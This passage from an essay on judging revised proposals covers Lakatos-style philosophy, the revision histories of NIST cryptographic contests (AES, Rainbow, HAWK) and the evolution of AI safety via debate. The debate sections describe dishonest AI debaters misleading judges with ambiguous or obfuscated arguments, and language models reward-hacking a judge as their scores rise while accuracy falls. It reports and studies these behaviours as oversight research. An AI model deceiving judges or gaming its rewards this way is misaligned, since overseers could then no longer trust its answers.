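where r is the number of holes in faces, t the number of tunnels and c the number of cavities. This covers all five solids, so it claims more than the restricted theorems do. It also makes predictions about solids that nobody in the story has considered. If a small cube sits on the side of the drilled cube, then r is 3 and t is 1, so the total should be 3. Counting gives 24 − 36 + 15 = 3.

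Naming an assumption is an improvement only if the argument used that assumption. The pupils argue about whether a cylinder is a polyhedron. It has three faces, two edges and no vertices, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 1 instead of 2. One pupil observes that they could exclude it by requiring every polyhedron to have at least 17 edges. That condition would also exclude an ordinary cube, and Cauchy's proof never depended on it.

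Lakatos also saw that each condition added by this method protects the theorem from counterexamples but makes it apply to fewer solids. A pupil in his dialogue therefore recommends looking for a deeper proof that needs fewer conditions.

### Whether a test can refute anything

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave a general reason to doubt that a failed test can refute a theory. A theory predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions. If H is the theory, A the other assumptions and O the predicted observation, then the argument runs:

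1. If H and A are both true, O will happen.
2. O did not happen.
3. So H and A are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of the assumptions behind it is false. W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs.

Alignment researchers would face this problem if they tested debate. Suppose they train two debaters as Buhl and colleagues describe, and the agent makes more mistakes than the argument allows. The designers could still defend debate by blaming a bias the judges share or training that stopped too early, and they might be right.

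Popper answers that scientists can still agree not to make such excuses. Lakatos would let the designers blame the judges, but he would expect that explanation to yield a testable prediction. If biased judges caused the mistakes, better judges should reduce them. If the designers replace the judges, then lengthen the training, then use a larger model, and the mistakes continue each time, no single result has refuted debate. But the series of explanations is what Lakatos called degenerating, and outsiders have good reason not to believe the next one.

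### Whether the verdict comes too late

Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover. Paul Feyerabend thought this admission ruined Lakatos's method. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue with them, the method forbids nothing, which Feyerabend saw as no real improvement on having no rules.

Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise research, not advice about what to work on. Scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that is allowed to call people criminals but not to arrest them. He had sent Lakatos drafts of this argument for years, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no answer to it and the problem is still open.

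One of Lakatos's own verdicts shows that a programme judged to be degenerating can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with him, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain that, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

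Feyerabend's objection is strong when someone is deciding which research to fund, but much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to rely on a method this year. A proposal that may recover in ten years is still not safe to use now, and the developer can refuse to use it without asking anyone to stop working on it. The alignment approaches that look worst today may deserve some funding for the same reason the environmental explanation of IQ did.

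### Three questions for a revised proposal

These arguments suggest three questions a critic can ask the designer of any revised proposal. The purchasing agent, with its daily spending limit and ban on contracts, can serve as an example.

**Does the proposal claim less than before?** A critic can check by listing what would have refuted the old version and seeing whether it would still refute the new one. The designer had claimed to limit what the agent could cost its owner. Suppose that, when told about the danger of contracts, he had answered that the limit applied only to money paid the same day. A ruinous contract would then no longer have counted against him, even though the wording of the rule had not changed. Claiming less can be right, as it was for convex polyhedra, but the designer should say that he is doing it, because people may be relying on the broader claim.

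**Does the revision name the assumption that failed?** The ban on contracts doesn't name the assumption behind the daily limit, which was that the agent can cost its owner money only by spending it. Once somebody states this assumption, critics can see that contracts are one exception among many, since the agent could also guarantee another company's debt, or cancel an order and incur a fee. In the builder–breaker game, the breaker used the human simulator to expose a similar assumption, that only an honest reporter would do well on cases people understand.

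**Does the revision offer a new test?** The designer might replace all his rules with a limit on the total the owner could come to owe because of the agent's actions that day. A critic could then test the limit by giving the agent a chance to guarantee a debt, which none of the earlier objections mentioned. The designer should say beforehand what he expects and which result he would accept as a failure, because afterwards he can always blame something else. If nobody can build the system yet, a new counterexample can serve as the test, provided he answers it without changing the proposal again.

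## How cryptographers treat a changed scheme, and what became of repaired ones

Cipher designers also change their schemes, often after outsiders have spent months analyzing and attacking the original. Cryptographers count the earlier analysis only where it still applies to the changed scheme. If most of that analysis no longer applies, they treat the scheme as new and unexamined.

### What carries over

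A block cipher scrambles a message one block at a time, using repeated rounds of similar steps. Its key schedule turns the secret key into subkeys for the rounds. Many ciphers also use S-boxes, tables that replace small groups of bits with others. An attack usually relies on particular properties of such parts, whether it succeeds or fails. A failed attack suggests that the cipher resists that method. Either result carries over to a new version only if the designers kept those properties.

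Suppose outsiders have published ten studies of a cipher. Three rely only on the key schedule, four only on the S-boxes, one on both, and two on neither. If the designer changes only the key schedule, six studies still apply. If he changes only the S-boxes, five still apply. If he changes both, only two still apply, and the cipher is nearly a new one, even though each change looked modest.

Counting studies is a crude measure, since one of the lost studies might have been worth more than all the others. An expert also has to spend time rereading each study to find out what it relied on, even if it turns out that nothing has changed.

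### Four ciphers that changed during a contest

NIST applied this rule when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidate ciphers in August 1998 and gave outsiders until April 1999 to comment on them. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999) explain in *Status Report on the First Round* that NIST had promised to allow small modifications but no "substantial redesigns". It allowed small modifications in case every candidate turned out to have a security problem. NIST later added that it would refuse any change likely to invalidate most of the first round's analysis.

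The designers of four candidates asked for changes.

| Cipher | Problem with the original | Proposed change | NIST's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRYPTON | 2³² of its 256-bit keys are weak | new key schedule and new S-boxes | rejected |
| MARS | needs too much memory for cheap smart cards | subkeys generated in four batches | accepted |
| HPC | one 128-bit key in 256 has 2³⁰ equivalents that encrypt identically | a correction for the equivalent keys | moot |
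| SAFER+ | two attacks on the version with 256-bit keys | a corrected key schedule | moot |

CRYPTON's fault was tiny, since a user who picked a 256-bit key at random would have a 1 in 2²²⁴ chance of getting a weak one. NIST classed it among the lesser attacks and did not consider it serious enough on its own to eliminate the cipher. The repair was much larger than the fault, because the designer replaced the S-boxes as well as the key schedule. NIST objected to the combination of changes, which would have required significant re-analysis.

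Schneier had already complained in *The AES Candidates* (Dr. Dobb's, 1998) that CRYPTON's author was breaking NIST's rules by changing the design after the deadline, though he thought the cipher had some clever elements. Schneier had a stake in the competition because his own Twofish was a rival candidate.

The change to MARS also invalidated some analysis, but it affected only how the cipher generated its subkeys. NIST judged that most of the earlier work still applied and that the change would improve an already strong candidate.

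NIST did not need to decide whether the changes to HPC and SAFER+ were small enough, because both ciphers were slow on most computers and neither would have reached the second round even if its repair had worked. NIST also said it couldn't establish whether the new HPC was secure.

Adding rounds is often the simplest way to strengthen a cipher, and it leaves the other parts unchanged. Yet Knudsen, who had designed one candidate and helped design another, notes in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that no designer changed the number of rounds, although he believed some of the ciphers had too few for long-term security.

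### Why a repair counted against a cipher

NIST took a request for a security fix as an admission that the cipher needed improvement. It preferred candidates that had come through the same review without needing a fix. It was also concerned that a weakness found in the first round might indicate others.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose half of ciphers come from careful designers and half from careless ones. Reviewers find a flaw in 5% of the careful designers' ciphers and 50% of the careless designers'. After any repairs, 10% of the careful designers' ciphers and 50% of the careless designers' still contain another flaw, whether or not reviewers found one earlier. A cipher in which reviewers found a flaw then has a 46% chance of containing another, compared with 24% for a cipher in which they found nothing. Even if the repair worked, the need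 for it suggests that the designer was careless.

The result depends on how much designers differ. If they were all equally careful, finding a flaw in one cipher would not make a second flaw more likely, and both ciphers would have the same chance of containing an undiscovered one. NIST was also free to be suspicious because it had ten candidates with no major known attack. With no sound alternative, it might have had to accept a repaired cipher and study it for another year.

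NIST sometimes treated a cipher's earlier versions as an advantage. Nechvatal and colleagues credit RC6 for evolving from RC5, which cryptanalysts had already studied, and likewise credit CAST-256 for its descent from CAST-128. The eventual winner, Rijndael, was a variant of an earlier cipher called Square. A history of revision can therefore count in a scheme's favour if much of the old analysis still helps people understand the new version.

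### The rules of 2020

NIST later ran a contest for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. By July 2020 it had chosen seven finalists, and eight alternates that it thought might be ready for standardisation later. *Guidelines for submitting tweaks for Third Round Finalists and Candidates* (Moody, 2020) set out what the designers could still change.

The designers had to submit a short document listing every modification. NIST would check whether the changes significantly affected the design, "requiring a major re-evaluation". It expected only minor changes from the finalists but gave the alternates more latitude. It warned that a large change might mean a scheme would not be ready for some time.

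Giving the alternates more freedom makes sense because there was more time to re-examine them. A change of the same size does more harm to a scheme that people may start using next year.

The written list also helps critics. Without it, each critic would have to compare two long specifications to see which of their results still held, and might miss a change that looked minor.

### Why cryptanalysts' time decides so much

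Reviewers could in theory analyse every new version from the beginning, but there are too few reviewers. In the AES contest, NIST received no security comments on some of the 15 candidates, and a lack of comments can mean that nobody analysed the cipher.

Danilo Gligoroski, who designed a scheme called Edon-K, took this into account when he gave it up. In *OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Lequesne, Tillich and Gligoroski, 2018), he congratulated the two researchers who had broken it and mentioned a possible repair, increasing the rank of a matrix. He withdrew the scheme anyway because he thought people should turn to good submissions that had not yet received much attention.

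The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who organised a later contest for ciphers, has tried to estimate the risk that remains after a few years of review. He defines p(M) as the share of schemes publicly broken within M months. Five of the 15 AES candidates suffered major published attacks within about a year, so p(12) is roughly a third on that small sample. NIST had verified only three of the five attacks when it chose its finalists. One cipher, MAGENTA, was broken during the question session at the conference where it was introduced.

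If p(∞) is the share that somebody will break eventually, the chance that a scheme is breakable after it has survived 36 months is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which critics break 100 of 1,000 schemes within 36 months and another 10 over the next 12 years. A scheme that survives the first 36 months then has at least a 10 in 900 chance of being breakable, or about 1.1%. He asks whether it makes sense for cryptographers to worry about a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance that a user picks a weak key, but apparently not about a chance above 1% that the winner of a contest is breakable.

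By the same figures, a scheme that nobody has examined has at least an 11% chance (110 in 1,000) of being breakable, so a complete redesign raises the risk tenfold from 1.1%. A smaller change leaves the risk between 1.1% and 11%, depending on how much of the earlier analysis still applies. This assumes that the new version is no better than a typical first attempt. A designer who has learned from three years of criticism may do better, but it isn't safe to assume this, because repairs to some schemes have failed.

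A scheme can survive for years and then suddenly be broken. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, grew out of a design published in 2011. NIST kept it under consideration in 2022, partly because its keys were small, and researchers broke it that same year. As Anthropic recalls, the attack took an hour on a laptop. A later attack took 11 seconds to break the largest version, which was designed to withstand 2²⁵⁶ operations. Surviving for 11 years was real evidence that SIKE was secure, even though it had been breakable the whole time.

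### When only the numbers are wrong

A scheme can fail because its design is unsound, or only because its designers set a parameter too low, such as the key size or the number of rounds. In the second case, raising the parameter may be enough to repair the scheme, and most of the earlier analysis will probably still apply. Bernstein complains that contests have often eliminated such schemes even when versions with larger parameters would have remained competitive. He asks whether a contest should measure the best available trade-off between speed and security or "the designer's luck in initial parameter selection".

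The opposite choice, a large security margin, is also risky. Serpent's designers used twice as many rounds as they believed necessary. NIST praised its security margin, but Serpent was slow and Rijndael won. A designer who expects one deadline and no second chance has to guess how far attacks will improve, and loses if the guess is much too high or too low.

NIST was more forgiving in the contest for quantum-resistant schemes. In a reply under Moody's announcement, Bernstein quotes NIST's earlier assurance that it would not "kick out a scheme just because they set their parameters wrong". If an attack showed that a version was weaker than claimed but didn't cast doubt on the scheme's maturity, NIST would move that version to a lower security category and might encourage the designers to submit a larger one.

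Bernstein also criticised this policy because designers could submit a very small, fast version to attract attention, knowing that the worst likely penalty was losing that version. He thought the tactic had worked on NIST, which praised the speed of versions with weak security claims. He has criticised contests both for punishing a bad first choice of parameters and for letting designers benefit from a reckless one. These complaints are compatible, because a contest could let designers enlarge their parameters and then judge speed only on the enlarged version.

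### LOKI, which failed three times

The LOKI ciphers are the clearest example of repairs that did not help. Their designers published LOKI89, revised it as LOKI91 after other cryptographers found weaknesses, and entered LOKI97 in the AES contest. Schneier wrote in Dr. Dobb's that all three were broken by differential attacks, which exploit how small differences between messages spread through a cipher.

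LOKI97 needed to resist at least 2¹²⁸ guesses, the number of possible keys at its shortest permitted length. Nechvatal and colleagues report that NIST verified attacks using only about 2⁵⁶ messages. By one estimate, LOKI97 would have needed more than twice its 16 rounds. It was also slow, and NIST found no significant advantage in it.

LOKI97 was a major redesign. It encrypted 128-bit blocks, twice the size of its predecessors', so it would count as a new scheme under NIST's rule, and the earlier analysis could give little assurance that it was secure. Little carried over except the family name and some of the designers' habits. Its failure is therefore better evidence for NIST's suspicion that one flaw may be a sign of others than for any claim about small repairs.

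### Oil and Vinegar, which recovered

Jacques Patarin proposed the Oil and Vinegar signature scheme in 1997. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are usually very hard to solve, but the signer knows a secret way to rewrite them with two kinds of unknown, oil and vinegar, so that no equation multiplies two oil unknowns together. Once the signer picks random values for the vinegar unknowns, the equations become linear in the oil unknowns and easy to solve.

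Patarin used equal numbers of oil and vinegar variables. In 1998 Aviad Kipnis and Adi Shamir showed that this balance let an attacker separate the two efficiently. Kipnis then joined Patarin and Louis Goubin to repair the scheme, and in 1999 they published unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, which has more vinegar variables than oil.

The old attack still works against the new version in principle, but each extra vinegar unknown multiplies the work required by about q, the number of values that an unknown can take. If q is 256, twenty extra unknowns multiply the work by about 2¹⁶⁰. They also make keys and signatures larger. One of the designers had invented the attack, which helped. They changed the one feature on which it depended, and they could calculate how much protection they gained.

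Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar reached the second round of NIST's newer signature contest in 2024. Cryptanalysts have lowered some estimates of its strength since 1999, but none is known to have broken it outright.

### Rainbow, a variant that failed

Large public keys are the main drawback of unbalanced Oil and Vinegar. In 2005 Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow, which stacks several layers of the scheme. The oil unknowns of one layer serve as vinegar unknowns in the next, so Rainbow can use smaller keys and signatures.

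Rainbow became a finalist in NIST's contest in 2020, but improved attacks had already weakened it. In the discussion under his guidelines, Moody repeated NIST's demand that Rainbow's designers adjust its parameters before it was ready for standardisation. Another participant, Kirk Fleming, pointed out that one version, claimed to meet NIST's fourth security category, now fell below the third.

Rainbow's designers adjusted the parameters, and in 2021 Ward Beullens published attacks that put the new ones below NIST's security requirements too. In 2022 he found a much faster attack, which took an average of 53 hours on a laptop to recover a secret key for the smallest version in the contest's second round. NIST did not standardise Rainbow.

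Beullens's 2022 attack exploits Rainbow's layers, so it does not break the older scheme, unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, which has no layers. Cryptographers had learned a lot from decades of work on Oil and Vinegar about what the two schemes share, but much less about the layers Rainbow added.

In 1999, NIST was more suspicious of security fixes than of changes made for efficiency. Oil and Vinegar complicates that approach, because its security fix has lasted while the change that made it more efficient created a new weakness. The amount of new structure a change adds may be a better guide to its risk than the designer's reason for making it.

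### HAWK, whose designers chose not to repair it again

HAWK's security depended on hiding a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 2,048 for HAWK-1024. The scheme started with a very simple grid and disguised it by changing the coordinates. The public key described the disguised grid, and an attacker who could undo the disguise could sign messages as the key's owner.

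The HAWK team relied on two assumptions. The first was that nobody could efficiently undo the disguise. The second, about forgery, was that an attacker who has seen many short vectors in the lattice, which are arrows between nearby grid points, should not be able to produce another. Trivial answers, such as the reverse of a vector the attacker has already seen, don't count.

In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that turned known arrows into new ones. This broke the assumption about forgery, though it gave no way to forge a HAWK signature. For the contest's second round, the HAWK team amended the assumption to exclude answers obtained from that symmetry. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, marks the assumption as "Patched" in a table of HAWK's assumptions. The change resembles the pupil's redefinition of "polyhedron" to exclude awkward solids, but it had some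 justification, since the excluded answers didn't threaten the signatures.

van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, checked the amended assumption and found good reason to believe it. They also showed that an attacker who knew a symmetry of a certain other kind could undo the disguise by solving a problem of at most half the size. This would roughly halve HAWK's security measured in bits. They knew of no way to find such a symmetry, so their work didn't affect HAWK at the time.

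NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026 because it performed well and was simple to implement. But NIST also said that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" still needed to be better understood (discussed in Mattsson and Apon, 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*).

In June, Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a separate claim in the specification, that HAWK had certain extra protections without any additional safeguard. Some of these protections have to hold even when an attacker chooses his own public key, but HAWK's reference program hardly checked whether a key was valid. A standard safeguard existed for this purpose, so it looked as though a small change could fix the fault.

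The same month, four researchers proposed an attack that would have broken HAWK completely if four unproven assumptions about numbers were right. They said they had not tested the assumptions. Saarinen tested them by building the attack in about 48 hours with the help of two AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. The second result is weak evidence, because even at the earlier success rate, 51 trials would all fail about 70% of the time. The stronger evidence was that a number governing how often the attack succeeds had risen from 242 to 87,330, which means the attack quickly becomes hopeless as HAWK gets larger. One of the four researchers, Cong Ling, later accepted that an assumption had been wrong.

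Straznickas and Weis published their attack on July 28. Claude had found the kind of symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had warned about. According to Saarinen, most of the ingredients were already well known to the HAWK team. Van Gent said afterwards that only one modest step had been missing.

The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, but Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, which gave them time to decide. They could have enlarged the scheme instead, but a comparison with NIST's security categories suggests why they didn't. NIST defines each category by the approximate number of gates, or elementary logical operations, that a break should require.

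| Version | Category claimed | Gates required | Estimate before the attack | Estimate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 1 | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 5 | 2²⁷² | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Both versions now fell far short of their claimed security. HAWK-1024 still exceeded the requirement for category 1, so the designers could have offered it in that category in place of HAWK-512. But the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) relays a remark from NIST's forum that HAWK-1024's public key and signature together were already about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme NIST had standardised. Moving HAWK-1024 down would have sacrificed the size advantage that made HAWK attractive.

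The designers' explanation agrees with this. The Hacker News reports that they considered doubling the parameters or using a more complicated lattice, and concluded that either would make HAWK uncompetitive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people can still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The team had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far".

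The HAWK team could have repaired its scheme. It withdrew because the repaired scheme would have offered nothing that an existing one didn't, not because cryptographers distrust repaired schemes. Ducas still wants to pursue the underlying idea, and says that without the pressure of standardisation the team can take the time to understand it properly.

HAWK still gives some support to NIST's older suspicion. An overlooked symmetry broke one of its assumptions in 2024, and a different overlooked symmetry weakened the other in 2026. The amendment held up, but anyone who took the first failure as a sign that nobody yet understood HAWK's symmetries well enough would have been right.

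HAWK's last two months also suggest that re-examining a changed scheme may be getting easier. Within days, AI helped Saarinen refute a false attack and helped Anthropic find a real one. If outsiders can do this routinely, a contest could accept larger changes. Human time is still the limit when a result is hard to check, as it was for the attack on weakened AES.

### What the histories show about rates

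The failure rate among these repaired schemes depends on what counts as a repair and what counts as a failure. Of LOKI91, LOKI97, unbalanced Oil and Vinegar and the amended HAWK, only unbalanced Oil and Vinegar is still in good standing, so three of the four failed. If Rainbow's adjusted parameters count as another repair, four of five failed. If a case counts as a failure only when the repair itself failed, HAWK is not one, because its amended assumption survived.

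We can learn little from four cases about how often revised schemes fail. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, three failures out of four would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). They were not drawn at random. People remember LOKI because it failed three times, and HAWK because an AI system found the attack. A list that began with Square and Rijndael would make revised schemes look much better. Small repairs that work often go unnoticed because they are absorbed into a scheme's final specification.

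A fair test would also need a comparison group, because schemes that nobody repaired fail too. SIKE failed after 11 years, and a third of the AES candidates failed within about a year. To find out whether repaired schemes do worse, somebody would have to list all the schemes submitted to several contests, record which ones their designers repaired, and compare what share of each group failed over the same number of years under similar scrutiny. Scrutiny is hard to equalise because cryptanalysts may pay special attention to a repaired scheme that has already shown weakness, or they may be tired of it.

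NIST's rules make this evidence harder to collect. The AES contest produced three proposed security repairs, to CRYPTON, HPC and SAFER+, and none reached the second round. NIST may have been right to suspect them, but the contest never tested whether they were sound. After NIST eliminated them, cryptanalysts concentrated on the five finalists and few people had a reason to study the repairs.

The individual histories are more useful than the count. Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar shows that a scheme can recover from a complete break and last for more than 25 years. Rainbow shows that building on a well-studied scheme doesn't protect the parts a designer adds. In both cases, asking which earlier results still applied to the new version would have been more informative than asking only whether the scheme had ever needed a repair.

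## Two alignment proposals followed through their revisions: debate and impact penalties

Two alignment proposals have written histories long enough to follow from version to version, even though no standards body decides on changes to such proposals. Debate, proposed in 2018, is the method behind the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues. Impact penalties, which discourage an AI from causing side effects, are an older idea, but two detailed versions appeared at about the same time as debate. Researchers were still working on both debate and impact penalties in 2026.

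### The original debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a game in which two copies of an AI take turns making short statements and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting, according to the paper.

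A short debate can settle a very large question because the judge follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Bob makes her give a figure for each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

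Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a program that has to finish in a reasonable time. Working alone, the program can answer only questions in the class P. If an AI gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can check answers to questions in the larger class NP. If two AIs with unlimited computing power debate in front of it for many rounds, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes questions that need only a modest amount of memory but could take an astronomically long time. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy because they didn't expect real AI systems to be able to answer every question in PSPACE.

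Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

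Much of the improvement came from one rule, which made the liar name a false digit before any pixels were revealed and stick to it. Without it, any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar who doesn't have to commit to one digit is harder to catch, and a designer who never fixes what "important" means is harder to refute for the same reason.

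The experiment left the harder questions open because the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, they found their moves by search rather than training, and no person acted as judge. Irving and colleagues gave ten reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear. They also saw that their method for checking a long simulation fails if the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose random events that each look plausible but lead to an extremely improbable final result.

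### New rules, and a problem they didn't solve

Researchers at OpenAI then tried debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from late 2019 on how a judge who isn't an expert can get correct answers from experts. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, continues the account with debates about physics problems. The dishonest side kept finding tricks, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules.

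| What a dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| make true claims that mislead when taken together | the debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later | the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater |
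| return to the same question forever | a debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| say 99.99% when the right figure is 98%, and still usually win | the score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |
| exploit claims whose truth depends on other claims | debaters give probabilities that take the earlier answers into account |

The saved copy deals with ambiguous claims. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, but each half looks right if the debater counts 5 in both. The opponent can ask the saved copy whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5. The copy isn't told which half is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to defend that half.

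Barnes and Christiano report that this rule also extended the mathematical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. But ambiguity remained a problem, and in 2025 Buhl and colleagues were still worried about debaters who switch definitions.

None of the new rules helped with obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano's term for long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

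To defend any false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. A long honest argument looks almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks is correct.

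As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, somebody could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. A reader suggested that the honest debater could object to the whole style of argument. Barnes and Christiano replied that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix, so they weakened their claim. They had hoped that debaters could justify a huge argument by exploring small parts of it, but now called this hope "overly optimistic". If the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a conclusion only if its argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. If the argument is short enough to write out, a program trained to imitate a human could check every step. Barnes and Christiano thought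 amplification might have the same limitation.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The mathematical results of 2018 and 2020 assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption by designing debates that the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has no limit. Its rules also work when steps involve chance, which solves the simulation problem that Irving and colleagues had left open.

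Human effort also stays small, because the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the AI's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. The AI writes out all the reasoning behind its draft, the opponent points to a faulty step, and a person judges that step. The researchers also put one of their main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

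This version avoids obfuscated arguments because nobody divides a claim into parts that neither side can check. But it loses much of debate's appeal because the AI has to produce its complete reasoning in a form that careful people could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form may be far too long for the AI to write, even when the AI's own calculation is short. If the AI's calculation takes 10,000 steps and the human version takes the cube of that, the AI would have to write out a trillion steps.

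### Giving the flaw a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to dividing claims into parts but gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim, marks its estimate as too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the last level, a person's judgement decides. The prover earns points for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the rewards grow at each level.

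The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims, for each one, that it doesn't contain the smaller factor. One range must contain it, so the estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably pick a claim where this estimate is badly wrong. If it picks at random, it usually gets a true claim that the estimator gave only a 10% chance of being false. If it then divides that range into ten smaller ones, the chance given to each new claim falls to about 1%, and the prover has almost nothing to gain by continuing.

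Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this game:

1. An honest prover can win against any estimator, as long as it can answer every smaller claim itself and its argument is stable.
2. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps its reward low while using only moderately more computation, even if the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the parts can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Suppose a claim that a drug works is based on nine studies. If the claim needs all nine to be sound, giving each study a 5% chance of being wrong can create up to 45% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 9. If any five sound studies are enough, at least five must fail to overturn the conclusion,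 so the doubt is at most 9 × 5% / 5 = 9%, and ρ is 1.8.

Stability also determines how well training works. If the prover breaks its argument down through d levels, an honest prover can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this is about 1/10 for the robust argument, which needs five studies, and 1/6,561 for the fragile one, which needs all nine. The estimator has to be accurate enough to detect this reward, and by the formula in the proof, that takes about 390,000 times as much computation for the fragile argument as for the robust one.

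In the new game, then, correct but fragile arguments may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes debate less useful but not less safe, because a dishonest prover still can't win. They suggest making arguments stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But nine studies that used the same faulty instrument provide little more evidence than one, so safety would then depend on the evidence being independent, which the game can't check.

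The second result also proves less than a developer would want, because it shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs the estimator using the right answers at every step, while ordinary training would have to find it without them.

A revised version of the paper in July 2026, with three more authors, acknowledged an error in the original main theorem and changed the definition of stability. The old definition limited the estimator's error on each claim given the answers to the earlier ones. The new one limits only the overall error on each claim, so it also covers an estimator who assumes that several studies fail together. The mistaken theorem had been in print for about a year, even though the paper was by specialists and its whole argument was explicit enough to check.

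### What happened when researchers trained debaters

By 2026 researchers could test debate on language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes training on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. When the researchers trained a single model to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem, and accuracy rose along with the judge's scores. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they had the right answers, which they wouldn't have in the cases debate is meant for.

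In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete working version of prover–estimator debate and trained it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the incentives still went wrong. This counts against the hope that getting the rewards right is enough. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover whether a particular training method will find the right strategies.

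Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that debate would work well once judges were good enough, and asked whether people were. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found such a threshold for AI judges on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

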